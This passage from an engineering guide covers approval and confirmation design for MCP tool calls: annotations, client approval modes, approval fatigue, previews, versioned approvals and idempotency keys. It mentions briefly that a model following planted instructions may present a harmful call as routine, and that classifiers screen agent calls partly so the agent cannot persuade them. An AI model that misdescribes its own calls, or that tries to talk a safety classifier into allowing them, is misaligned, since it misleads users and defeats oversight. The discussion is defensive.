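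A rule that applies to many tools, such as "ask before doing anything irreversible", fits better in the system prompt, where the client's developer can write it once. The tool descriptions can then supply the facts the rule depends on. If the server's developer doesn't know which clients will use the tool, it is safer to repeat the rule in the description, as above, because some clients won't include it in their system prompts.

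The text that a tool returns after a call should also describe what the call changed. A message such as "Deleted 'Spring fair', 12 attachments and 3 backup copies. This cannot be undone." lets the model give the user an accurate account. If the tool returns only "Project deleted", the model can't tell the user about the backups. In MCP, a server can mark each part of a result as meant for the user, the model or both, and this message should go to both.

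Error messages can also prompt the model's next call. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format. But if `delete_project` fails because people are still using the project, and the error mentions a `force` option, the model may retry with `force`. The message should instead explain why the deletion failed and tell the model to check with the user.

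## Telling the user what a call will change

Even with a good tool description, a model can pick the wrong project or misread what the user wanted. The user can catch such mistakes if the client shows them the call before running it. But each confirmation request takes time, and people who see too many stop reading them. The client therefore has to choose which calls to ask about and what to tell the user about each one.

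### How a client decides whether to ask

A careful client could decide what to do with a call by making five checks, in this order:

1. Has the user or an administrator forbidden this kind of call? If so, block it.
2. Does the client have good reason to trust the server? If not, ignore the annotations and ask.
3. Is the tool marked destructive? If so, ask with a warning, even if the tool is also marked read-only.
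4. Is the tool marked read-only? If so, run the call.
5. Has the user already approved calls like this one? If so, run it. Otherwise, ask.

The third check should count only labels the developer has set. If a client filled in MCP's defaults first, it would show a warning for `list_tasks` when the developer had set only `readOnlyHint`. A tool with no annotations reaches the last check, where the client asks the user for approval. The client should ask before every call, since such a tool might delete something.

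The check for earlier approvals comes last so that one "yes" can't cover a series of deletions. One "yes" can still cover a series of emails, because `send_update` isn't destructive under MCP's wording and the user can approve it for the whole conversation. A client could prevent this by asking every time before it calls a state-changing tool that reaches outside parties.

In practice, the check for trust does little. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, most clients trust every server the user has installed. Yao and colleagues found that many clients don't use the destructive label.

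### What four clients do

ChatGPT's developer mode lets users connect ChatGPT to any MCP server. By default, it asks for confirmation before write actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT respects `readOnlyHint` and treats tools without that hint as write actions. Users can tell ChatGPT to remember their answer for a tool, but only within one conversation, and reloading the page brings the prompts back.

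Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has several approval settings for tools from connected apps. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) compares three of them. With `prompt`, Codex requests approval for every call, and with `auto`, only for tools whose annotations indicate a risk. With `writes`, which OpenAI added in July 2026, Codex runs read-only tools without approval and requests it for every other call. Users can't save an approval in this mode, so Codex requests it again each time. If a tool has a destructive annotation, Codex always requires approval, even if the tool also has a read-only hint, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users can also block an app's destructive tools by setting `destructive_enabled = false` (Vaughan, in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*).

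VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, relies more on the user's own settings. Its guide *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels. "Manual permissions", the default, asks about any action that the user's settings don't already allow. "Assisted permissions" has a language model assess each call and asks the user about any the model doesn't approve. "Allow all" never asks. A user can trust every tool from a server with one checkbox, or require approval for a particular tool every time. The guide doesn't mention MCP's annotations.

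Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans start in "auto mode", which replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts calls into safe and risky. Anthropic explains how this works in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Built-in tools that can't change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project. The classifier judges everything else, including calls to outside tools. If it blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

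The clients differ most when a tool has no annotations:

| Client and setting | What happens to an unannotated tool | How long an approval can last |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, developer mode | Asks | The rest of the conversation |
| Codex, `auto` | Runs it | The session or longer |
| Codex, `writes` | Asks | One call |
| VS Code, manual permissions | Asks, unless the user's settings allow it | Permanently, if the user chooses |
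| Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier decides | Until the user removes the saved rule |

If the developer of `delete_project` forgets the annotations, ChatGPT users see a prompt, but Codex users on `auto` may not see one, contrary to what MCP's defaults imply.

Claude Code's classifier depends less on the developer, but it may also have less information about the tool. In Anthropic's original design, it received only the user's messages and the calls. It could detect that "clear out the project" might not mean "delete it", but it probably couldn't detect that the call would delete the backups too.

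### What a useful confirmation states

ChatGPT and VS Code both let the user inspect the arguments of a call. For `delete_project`, a prompt that shows only the tool's name and arguments would look something like this:

```text
Allow delete_project?

{"project_id": 4817}

[Allow]  [Deny]
```

This is accurate, but few people know their projects by number, and nothing in it mentions the backups. A better prompt would be:

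```text
Delete the project "Spring fair"?

This removes its 34 tasks, 12 attachments and 3 backup copies
for all 6 people on the team. Nobody can restore them.

Details: delete_project, project number 4817

[Delete project]  [Keep project]
```

The better version names the object, describes the change and who else it affects, and makes clear that nobody can undo it. It still includes the actual arguments, in case the explanation is wrong. The buttons repeat the action, so someone who reads only the buttons still learns that the call deletes a project.

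The client can't write this prompt from the four annotations. It can take the project's number from the arguments, and the loss of the backups from the tool's description if the developer mentioned it there. But the project's name and attachment count are stored only on the server. The client could look them up with a read-only call, or the tool could compute a preview.

The model could also write the explanation, which is easier but less reliable. A model that has confused two projects will describe the wrong one, and a model that is following planted instructions may describe a harmful call as routine. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the text its classifier reads so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Users need similar protection, so the client should take the name and the arguments from the call and the server, not from the model's account.

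The prompt for a command should show the values that the computer will use. A user who sees `rm -r "$FOLDER"` can't tell which folder the command will delete. An agent framework by gradion-ai fills in Python variables before it asks for approval, so the user sees the real path. It also splits most combined commands and asks about each part separately, so that approving a harmless first step doesn't also approve a deletion that follows it. Tom's Hardware traced the deletion of a home directory to a clash between variables. Showing the real path might have helped there, but only if the developer had read it.

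Users also need a way to correct a call that is nearly right. In VS Code, they can't edit the arguments in an ordinary tool confirmation. According to *Use tools with agents*, they have to reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

### Do clients show effect labels yet?

In March 2026, MCP's maintainers wrote that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by annotation. The closest feature they knew of was GitHub's read-only mode, which leaves out tools that make changes. About 17% of users had enabled it.

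Clients now make more use of annotations to decide whether to ask for the user's approval. Codex's `writes` setting is based on `readOnlyHint`, and Codex also has an option to block destructive tools. There is less sign of progress in what clients show users. According to developers in the forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, ChatGPT shows a "write" badge in the details of a call. The badge gives some indication of the call's effect, but it wouldn't distinguish `create_task` from `delete_project`.

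The badge can also be wrong. The developers in that thread had set `readOnlyHint` to true, and ChatGPT still labelled their tools as writes and asked about every call. This suggests that ChatGPT hasn't always behaved as its documentation describes, though it erred on the side of caution. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor traced the same mislabelling to missing annotations, and adding the hints solved the problem.

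A read-only mode has an advantage over prompts because the user decides once, in advance, and can't approve a deletion by accident later. Codex also has a read-only mode, in which the agent can read files and answer questions but needs approval to edit anything, run commands or use the network. OpenAI recommends starting in this mode when a folder has no version control, since mistakes there are harder to undo. However, the agent can't finish many tasks in this mode. The project assistant could list the spring fair's remaining tasks, for example, but it couldn't clear out anything. The 17% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people worry about unwanted changes, since some of the others may never have heard of the mode and many presumably want the agent to make changes.

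### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grows. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

The rejected plans show that people who approve most calls will still disagree with the agent when they have something meaningful to judge. The plans aren't direct evidence that people approve calls carelessly, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because most of the calls were probably harmless.

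Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

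| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These striking results come from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers had little to lose. People may look more carefully at commands that could damage their own work. The experiment also can't show whether testers skipped the text or read it without understanding it. This matters to tool developers because a clearer explanation mainly helps people who read the prompt. Anthropic compared the testers to a classifier, but didn't compare a bare command to a prompt that explained the command's effects.

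Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

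Many people turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A client that asks too often may therefore lead users to turn prompts off entirely.

### Fewer prompts or more?

The argument for fewer prompts is that unnecessary ones make the necessary ones less effective. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that asking about trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It recommends that the agent and the user agree on a scope at the start, covering what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it has to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to book a business trip to London.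 Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers it will look for, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The user can then judge the trip as a whole and answer one question instead of a separate prompt for each booking.

The argument for more prompts is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether a colleague still needs the spring fair's files. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and could settle the question in a second if asked.

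Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's work for him, because other people would see the review comments and he would have to answer for them.

Codex's `writes` setting reflects the opposite view from auto mode. Vaughan argues that asking about every write keeps one "yes" from counting as approval for later writes. That is a good reason to ask again before a second deletion. But when an agent creates 60 tasks in a row, Anthropic's experiment suggests that the user will stop reading the prompts long before the end, and may then approve a deletion that appears among them.

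The evidence supports asking about few calls and explaining those well. A client for the project assistant could run `list_tasks` without asking, and run `create_task` and mention it afterwards, since the user can easily delete a task. It could show the user the text and recipients before calling `send_update`, unless the user has just dictated the message and named the recipients. It should always ask before calling `delete_project`. If a task needs many similar changes, the client could ask once about the whole list, as long as the approval covers only those items.

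### What the Model Spec asks the agent to disclose

The agent can also tell the user about side effects in its own messages. The Model Spec covers this in "Control and communicate side effects", a section that neither developers nor users can override. The section tells the model to keep its actions narrowly tailored to the task and to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm that the user might not have intended to allow.

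OpenAI's list of side effects includes purchases, emails, deleted files, edits to outside documents and wider access permissions. It also includes requests that only fetch a web page, if they contain sensitive data such as the user's social security number.

When several approaches would work, the model should prefer one that is easy to reverse, ideally one it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it can make a backup or do a dry run, which rehearses the step without changing anything. It can also document what it did and explain how to reverse it.

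OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant warns that both actions could be hard to undo, and offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the assistant starts without checking. This is a demanding standard, because the user explicitly asked for the deletions. Some users would find the question annoying, but it is one question about a large batch of emails, and it offers them a safer way to get nearly the same result.

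The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which isn't always how they do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target and explains that the model has to balance the advice on side effects against finishing the task quickly and well. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec in 87% of cases in OpenAI's published test. But the test's 596 prompts cover only text conversations, and OpenAI measures agent behavior internally, so the 87% doesn't show how often a model warns users before it deletes something.

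### Reporting changes after the task

The fewer prompts a client shows, the more users depend on an accurate report afterwards. The Model Spec's advice to document actions and explain how to reverse them is a good starting point. A useful report covers:

- Each change, with the name of the thing that changed and where it is.
- Which changes nobody can undo, and how to undo the rest.
- Anyone who received something, and any money spent.
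- Anything the agent skipped, failed to do or isn't sure about.

For the spring fair, the report could read:

```text
The "Spring fair" project is gone.

I deleted the project, including 34 tasks, 12 attachments and 3 backup copies, as you approved. I also emailed "The fair project is closed" to all 6 members. Neither action can be undone.

Can be undone:
- Added the task "Book the hall for next year" to "Events".
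  Delete the task if you don't want it.

Not done:
- The shared calendar still lists two fair meetings. I have
  no tool for changing it.
```

The irreversible changes come first because the user may need to act on them quickly, for example by writing to someone who received the email by mistake. The report leaves out calls that only read data, since a long list of searches would make the changes harder to find. The last item is there so the user doesn't assume that "cleared out" includes the calendar.

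The agent should base the report on what the tools returned rather than on its plan. The report can still be wrong because an agent may announce success without noticing that it acted twice. The client can help by keeping its own record of the calls. In ChatGPT's developer mode, users can expand each call to see its full input and output. Codex can export a log of its tool results that also shows whether each approval came from the user or from a setting, but OpenAI leaves this export off by default. With such a record, the client could list the changes itself and leave the model to explain them.

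## Tools whose effects depend on their arguments

Suppose the project assistant's developer merged its four tools into one, `manage_project`, with an `action` argument that can be `list_tasks`, `create_task`, `send_update` or `delete_project`. Annotations apply to the whole tool, so one set would have to cover all four actions. The problem is worse for two common kinds of tool. A shell tool runs any command the model writes, from `ls`, which lists files, to `rm -r`, which deletes a whole folder. A database query tool may run `SELECT`, which reads rows, or `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its contents.

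### What a single label costs

The developer can label such a tool by the worst thing it does or by what it usually does. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to `manage_project`, 95 to list tasks and 5 to delete a project. The client asks before running tools labeled destructive and runs tools labeled read-only without asking.

| Label | Prompts | Needless prompts | Deletions without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
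| Destructive (the worst case) | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Read-only (the usual case) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A correct label for each call | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under MCP's definitions, a read-only tool must never change anything, so only the worst-case label is accurate. But that label protects the user less than the table suggests. The user has to notice five deletions among 95 harmless requests, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. Someone who approves `manage_project` for the rest of the conversation when a call only lists tasks may also have approved the deletions.

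A severe label can also make the model switch to another tool. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) tested such a label on a harmless tool when the agent could do the same job another way. The label cut the share of runs in which agents called the tool from 92.8% to 51.7%, but barely changed the share in which they completed the task (98.9% to 96.7%). They mostly switched to the shell, where a client is even less able to predict what a call will do. The call rate fell from 100% to 81.7% in one agent program and from 98.3% to 45.0% in another. Kovalenko and Redchych found no such effect when they added MCP's plain hints to tool descriptions, so the wording of a label probably matters, and the choice of model may too.

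### Splitting the tool

The simplest remedy is to give reads and writes separate tools. Anthropic requires this in its directory and rejects any tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, and unsafe ones, such as POST or DELETE, even if the description explains which is which. Ideally, developers should also separate creating, updating and deleting. OpenAI's *Define tools* advises splitting operations that differ in their permissions, safety risks or need for confirmation.

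Splitting a tool gives the model more specifications to read. GitHub (2026) instead merged its tools for managing projects into `projects_list`, `projects_get` and `projects_write`, which saved around 23,000 tokens, or half the previous amount. This keeps most of the benefit of splitting, because no tool mixes reads with writes. Similarly, in a copy of GitHub's code on Glama, `issue_read` combines four ways of looking up an issue under one accurate read-only label. Labels for the write tools are less precise. `projects_write` both creates and updates items, so its `destructiveHint` has to be true for the updates, although creating an item only adds something.

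For a very large service, one tool per operation isn't practical. Cloudflare estimates that its full API would need 2,594 tools, whose specifications would take up about 1.17 million tokens. Its server instead offers tools called `search` and `execute` and uses about 1,000 tokens. The model writes a short program, and `execute` runs it. One call can therefore list every project and delete the finished ones, while the client receives only a single request to run code. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* warns that the software doesn't provide lasting approvals for individual operations within such a call. Developers have to add any approval step to the code that carries out each operation.

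A shell tool can't be split into read and write versions, because its argument is a program. A database query tool is easier to split, because the developer can connect the read version through an account that has no permission to write.

### Judging each call by its arguments

If the tool cannot be split, the client or server can classify each call when it arrives. For `manage_project`, this takes one line per action, plus a rule that any unfamiliar action counts as destructive. Free text is harder to classify. A program can recognise `SELECT` at the start of a query, but the query may call a stored function that changes data. Nor can a program tell from the command `python tidy.py` what the script does. If a classifier mistook two of the 95 reads for deletions and one of the five deletions for a read, the user would see only six prompts, but the agent would delete one project without a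 warning.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) also considers how much a call affects. Its design, mentioned earlier, runs in a company's system for managing work orders. Of the 85 tools, 45 are in read mode, 24 in write mode and 16 in commit mode. Commit mode is for irreversible or far-reaching changes and always requires a preview.

Each tool also has a starting risk level of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3), which the server adjusts for every call. The server adds one level each for affecting more than 10 things, handling a batch of more than five items, reaching another brand, overwriting published content, or having no way to undo the change. It subtracts one level for affecting exactly one thing and another for staying within the caller's own store. Calls that end up at high or critical need approval.

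| Call to `ticket.create`, which starts at low | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket for the caller's own store | 0 − 1 − 1, raised to the minimum of 0 | Low, runs at once |
| 50 tickets for the caller's own store | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | Medium, runs at once |
| 50 tickets across several stores of one brand | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | High, needs approval |

Adding up points can let a small scope cancel out an irreversible effect. Suppose `delete_project` started at high in this system. If the spring fair's project counts as one thing in the caller's own area, the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the deletion runs without approval. If the server instead counts the 34 tasks and 12 attachments, the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, which is critical. The design lets a developer avoid this problem by requiring approval for the tool whatever its score.

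In four weeks, the system handled 1,247 write and commit calls, and Pan and Hou judged 23 escalations unnecessary, or 1.8% of calls. At the average escalation rate of 18.3%, there would have been about 228 escalations, so roughly one in ten was unnecessary. They don't report how many risky calls the score let through, which would matter more to someone who lost data.

### Running a call before the model has settled on it

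Some systems save time by guessing the agent's next call. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao et al., 2026) retrieves a similar call from the user's history as a draft, which the model then verifies. The system could also run the draft before the model has finished. A wrong draft that only reads data wastes some work, but one that deletes data will already have deleted it by the time the model rejects the draft.

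SPECMEM therefore adds a flag called `safe_to_speculate` to each tool. It is true for read-only tools and for tools whose changes the system can hold back or compensate for. It is false for tools with irreversible effects, which have to wait until the model confirms the draft. The flag doesn't affect drafting, which still raises decoding speed to as much as 1.74 times normal.

Song and colleagues point out that idempotency would be the wrong test here, because deleting the wrong file even once is a loss. A call that isn't idempotent can be safe to run early inside a database transaction, because the system can cancel the transaction.

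One study compared three policies in simulated streams of 400 calls. In 45% of the calls, the agent used a tool with an irreversible effect. The draft always repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user meant a different object this time.

| Policy | Wrong irreversible calls per stream |
|---|---|
| Run every draft | 124 |
| Run risky drafts only if they closely match the request | 40 |
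| Run only drafts flagged as safe | 0 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, provided that the flags are correct. The more useful result is that the rule delayed about 41 risky drafts per stream that would have been right. All of the roughly 214 safe early calls still ran. Evidence outside the simulation, from replays of benchmark tasks, also supports the finding that the middle policy fails. A wrong draft can look almost identical to the request, as "delete the spring fair" does to "delete the summer fair". In the replays, some wrong drafts had a similarity of up to 0.9995 to the request, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of the wrong ones.

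Like any fixed label, the flag would have to mark `manage_project` as unsafe for every action. Song and colleagues argue that a three-way decision for each call would always do at least as well as a yes-or-no flag for each tool, but they leave it for future work. Their example is a payment that is safe only with an idempotency key, an identifier that stops the service from carrying out the same request twice. This example doesn't fit their own argument well, because the key prevents a second payment but not a first payment to the wrong person. A database query tool is a better example, because the system could run a `SELECT` early and hold back a `DROP TABLE`.

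### Asking the server before the call

The server often knows more than the client about what a call will do. Sam Morrow of GitHub, writing as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposed a way for MCP clients to ask. A SEP is a formal proposal to change the protocol. This one would work as follows:

1. The server marks a tool as one it can describe more precisely.
2. The model writes a call to that tool.
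3. Before running the call, the client sends its name and arguments in a `tools/resolve` request.
4. The server returns the tool's specification with annotations that fit those arguments.
5. The client decides whether to ask the user, then runs the call as usual.

For a call that only lists tasks, the exchange could look like this, in shortened form:

```text
Request:  tools/resolve
          manage_project, {"action": "list_tasks", "project_id": 4817}

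Response: manage_project
          readOnlyHint: true, destructiveHint: false
```

The server would return `destructiveHint: true` for the `delete_project` action, so the user in the earlier example would see 5 prompts instead of 100. Clients that don't support the new request would keep using the ordinary annotations, which would still describe the worst case. A client that wouldn't prompt the user anyway could skip the request.

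Morrow first proposed returning only the annotations. A reviewer worried that MCP would end up with a separate advance check for each kind of information, so the revised version returns the tool's whole specification. The specification could later include the price of a call or the permissions it needs, although the proposal leaves these out. Another reviewer, Connor Peet of Microsoft, liked the idea but pointed out that the returned specification might contain a different argument schema, which could invalidate the call the model had just written.

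SEP-1862 isn't part of MCP. According to MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, it gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026, and was still a draft in April. In late November, it wasn't on MCP's official list of accepted and final proposals. For now, a developer who wants different labels for a tool's different actions has to split it into separate tools.

Even if MCP adopts the proposal, a dishonest server could give a false answer to the new request as easily as it could publish a false annotation. A server that offers a shell often can't determine what a script will do without running it. The answer would use the same four hints, so it could indicate that a call deletes something but not that it deletes 12 attachments.

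### Previews and dry runs

A preview describes the specific change instead of classifying it. In Pan and Hou's design, a call can go through six phases: search for the target, settle any ambiguity, preview the change, carry it out, check the result, and recover from errors. In their example, an agent requests a ticket to replace a coffee machine at the "downtown branch". The preview shows that the server has matched this to the Downtown Branch with a confidence of 0.95 and will assign the job to Zhang Wei, who is on the morning shift. The server then waits for confirmation. Because the server chose the assignee, the call's arguments could not have shown who it would be.

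Of the 85 tools, 25 offer a preview, which is enough to cover the 16 commit tools but not all the write tools as well. The requirement to preview every commit depends on convention. The design's formal definition lets a tool go straight from choosing a target to making the change, and Pan and Hou acknowledge that no formal contract enforces the phases.

Pan and Hou tested the whole design on 50 tasks with one mid-range model, MiniMax-M2.7. With ordinary interfaces, the agent completed 32 tasks, and a person had to step in on 11. With the new design, it completed 44, and a person had to step in on 3, but the average response took 48% longer and used 37% more tokens. These results don't show how much previews contributed, because the new design also changed how the agent found records and recovered from errors. Most of the improvement seems to come from the agent using the wrong record number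 less often (in 2 tasks instead of 14). They didn't count unwanted changes.

For existing tools, a dry run can do the same job. `git clean -n` lists the files `git clean` would delete, and many databases can make a change inside a transaction, report how many rows it affected and then cancel it. `rm` has no such option, though, and a dry run of `send_update` can list the recipients but not predict their reactions. Developers also have to make sure the preview changes nothing. The command that emptied the personal website's database, `prisma migrate diff`, was only supposed to produce a comparison.

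### Plan first, apply after approval

Terraform is a program for managing servers and databases in the cloud. The user describes the desired setup in files. Terraform compares this with what exists and produces a plan that lists everything it would create, change or destroy. It makes the changes only after someone approves the plan.

A reviewer can still miss a deletion in a long plan. *A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that tidies up the names in Terraform files. The edits look cosmetic, but one makes Terraform destroy a production database and create a new one. The plan includes this change, but the reviewer skims the plan and approves it. The scenario comes from the founders of Encore, which sells an alternative to Terraform. Their product asks for separate confirmation before it removes a database that is no longer in use.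 Any planning tool could do something similar by listing irreversible changes first and asking about each one separately.

Agents also write plans, but these are usually written descriptions of planned actions, whereas Terraform computes its plan from the changes it is about to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system, ACE, that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code. A user who approves "clear out old projects" has approved a goal, which the agent could reach with either an archiving tool or `delete_project`.

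Approving a plan can also change which later calls need approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the option "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and switches to a mode in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The handbook stresses that approving a plan isn't "blanket permission for any method", so a user who cares about the method should include it in the plan, for example "archive, don't delete".

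### When the data changes after approval

A preview is accurate only for the moment when the server computes it. Suppose the user sees that deleting the spring fair's project will remove 12 attachments, but doesn't answer right away. Meanwhile, a colleague uploads the fair's final accounts. When the user approves the deletion, the server deletes 13 attachments, including the accounts, which the user never knew were there. *Approved Too Late* (2026) separates two requirements: the action must be acceptable when someone checks it, and the approval must still be valid when the system acts on it.

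A tool call's effect can change while it awaits approval, even if its arguments stay the same. Pan and Hou's system saves the exact parameters when it asks for approval and reuses them when it resumes, so the agent can't switch to another project. But the saved copy doesn't include a version of the data. The agent can also continue with other tasks while it waits, and one of those tasks might change the project.

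The solution is to tie the approval to a version:

1. The server gives the project a version number, which increases whenever its contents change.
2. The preview includes the current number, say 58.
3. After the user approves, the client sends the call with "only if the version is still 58".
4. The server checks the number and deletes the project in a single step, so that nothing can change in between.
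5. If the number is now 59, the server refuses, and the client shows the user a new preview.

EffectMatch, a system described in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), ties each approval to the targets, the values and the current state of the task, and gives it an expiry date. It also marks the approval as used before the first change, so a repeated request can't use it again. Existing software often lacks some of these protections. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's kit for building agents rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ from the approved ones. But in five of the configurations it tested, the same approval worked twice if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run and resumed it.

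Only some changes should cancel an approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, a user approves payment of invoice 4711, and then the company blocks the vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, so checking its version alone would let the payment through. The check has to cover every record that the decision depended on. A footprint could list these records if it included what the call reads. But if the check covers too much, a colleague who corrects a typo in a task will cancel the approval, and the user will have to answer the same question again.

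If the server doesn't support version numbers, the client can request a second preview just before the call and compare it with the one the user approved. This would detect the uploaded accounts, but not a file that arrives between the second preview and the call.

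## Unknown outcomes, retries and undoing a call

Suppose the project assistant also has a tool called `pay_invoice`. The user approves a payment of €600 to the spring fair's caterer, the client sends the call, and the call times out 30 seconds later. The payment may have failed before any money moved, it may have gone through but the reply was lost, or the payment service may still be processing it.

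The client gets the same timeout whether the payment failed, succeeded or is still in progress. The assistant should resend the payment only if it failed, because otherwise it would pay the caterer twice.

MCP's current version leaves this problem to the client and the server. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a client that loses its connection during a call can no longer resume the call and has to resend the whole request with a new ID. The server therefore can't use the ID to recognise the repeat. The server must treat the lost connection as a cancellation, but MCP only recommends that it stop work "as soon as practical", which may be after it has caused a side effect such as a payment.

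A client can also repeat a call when nothing has gone wrong. If a server needs more information from the user, the client collects the answer and sends the original call again (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that paid the invoice before requesting the information could pay it twice, unless it kept track of the payment.

### Why `idempotentHint` doesn't settle the matter

The correct value of `idempotentHint` for `pay_invoice` is false, because every call makes another payment. This value signals that repeating the call automatically is unsafe, but it doesn't show whether the payment went through or provide a safe way to try again.

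If the hint is true, the client can usually just repeat the call. But the hint covers only the call's own effects, not changes other people make before the retry. Suppose a call to `rename_project` times out, a colleague gives the project a different name, and the client then repeats the call. The repeat overwrites the colleague's change, even though the tool is idempotent.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), points out that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. Developers are responsible for it and may overlook it.

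### How an idempotency key works

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment company uses idempotency keys to avoid carrying out the same request twice:

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a key, preferably a long random string.
2. The client sends the payment request with the key.
3. Stripe starts the payment and saves its response under that key.
4. If the client gets no reply, it sends the same request with the same key.
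5. Stripe recognises the key and returns the saved response without charging the customer again.

If the repeated request has a different amount, Stripe returns an error. In version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old and then treat a repeated request as a new payment, so an agent that resumes a task two days later can't rely on the old key. If the saved response is a server error, the client gets the same error each time it repeats the request. In version 2, Stripe instead tries to finish the failed work where possible.

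The client has to store a random key somewhere that survives a crash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) avoids this by calculating the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time window. The agent can then recalculate the key, as long as it retries within the same window. But two genuine payments of €600 to the same caterer in the same window would also share a key, and the service would ignore one of them.

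A key added after the timeout is too late, because the original request doesn't carry it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what follows from each possible response to a timeout. Applied to the caterer, their analysis gives these numbers of payments:

| What the agent does after the timeout | If the payment had failed | If it was still in progress | If it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
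| Repeats it with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats it with a new key or no key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't repeat it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the original key and an extra one that offered no protection. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 cases when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly.

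An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the service recognises it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which a call succeeded but its reply was lost. Retrying without keys caused duplicates in 53% of runs. Adding a key to every call that made a change reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services recognised keys. There were no duplicates on those three.

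### Why checking first doesn't always work

Without a key, a careful agent would look up the caterer's payments before paying again. This works if the payment has already failed or succeeded, but not if it is still in progress. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can fix this for a tool that isn't idempotent and doesn't accept keys.

The proof compares a lost request, which the service never carries out, with a late request, which it carries out after a delay:

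1. Suppose the agent always gets the caterer paid when the request is lost, within some time T after the timeout. It can do this only by sending the payment again, so it must do so before T is up.
2. Now suppose the request is late instead, and the original payment goes through only after T. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer as for a lost request: no payment.
3. The agent can act only on what it observes, so it sends the payment again here too.
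4. The original payment then goes through as well, and the caterer receives €1,200.

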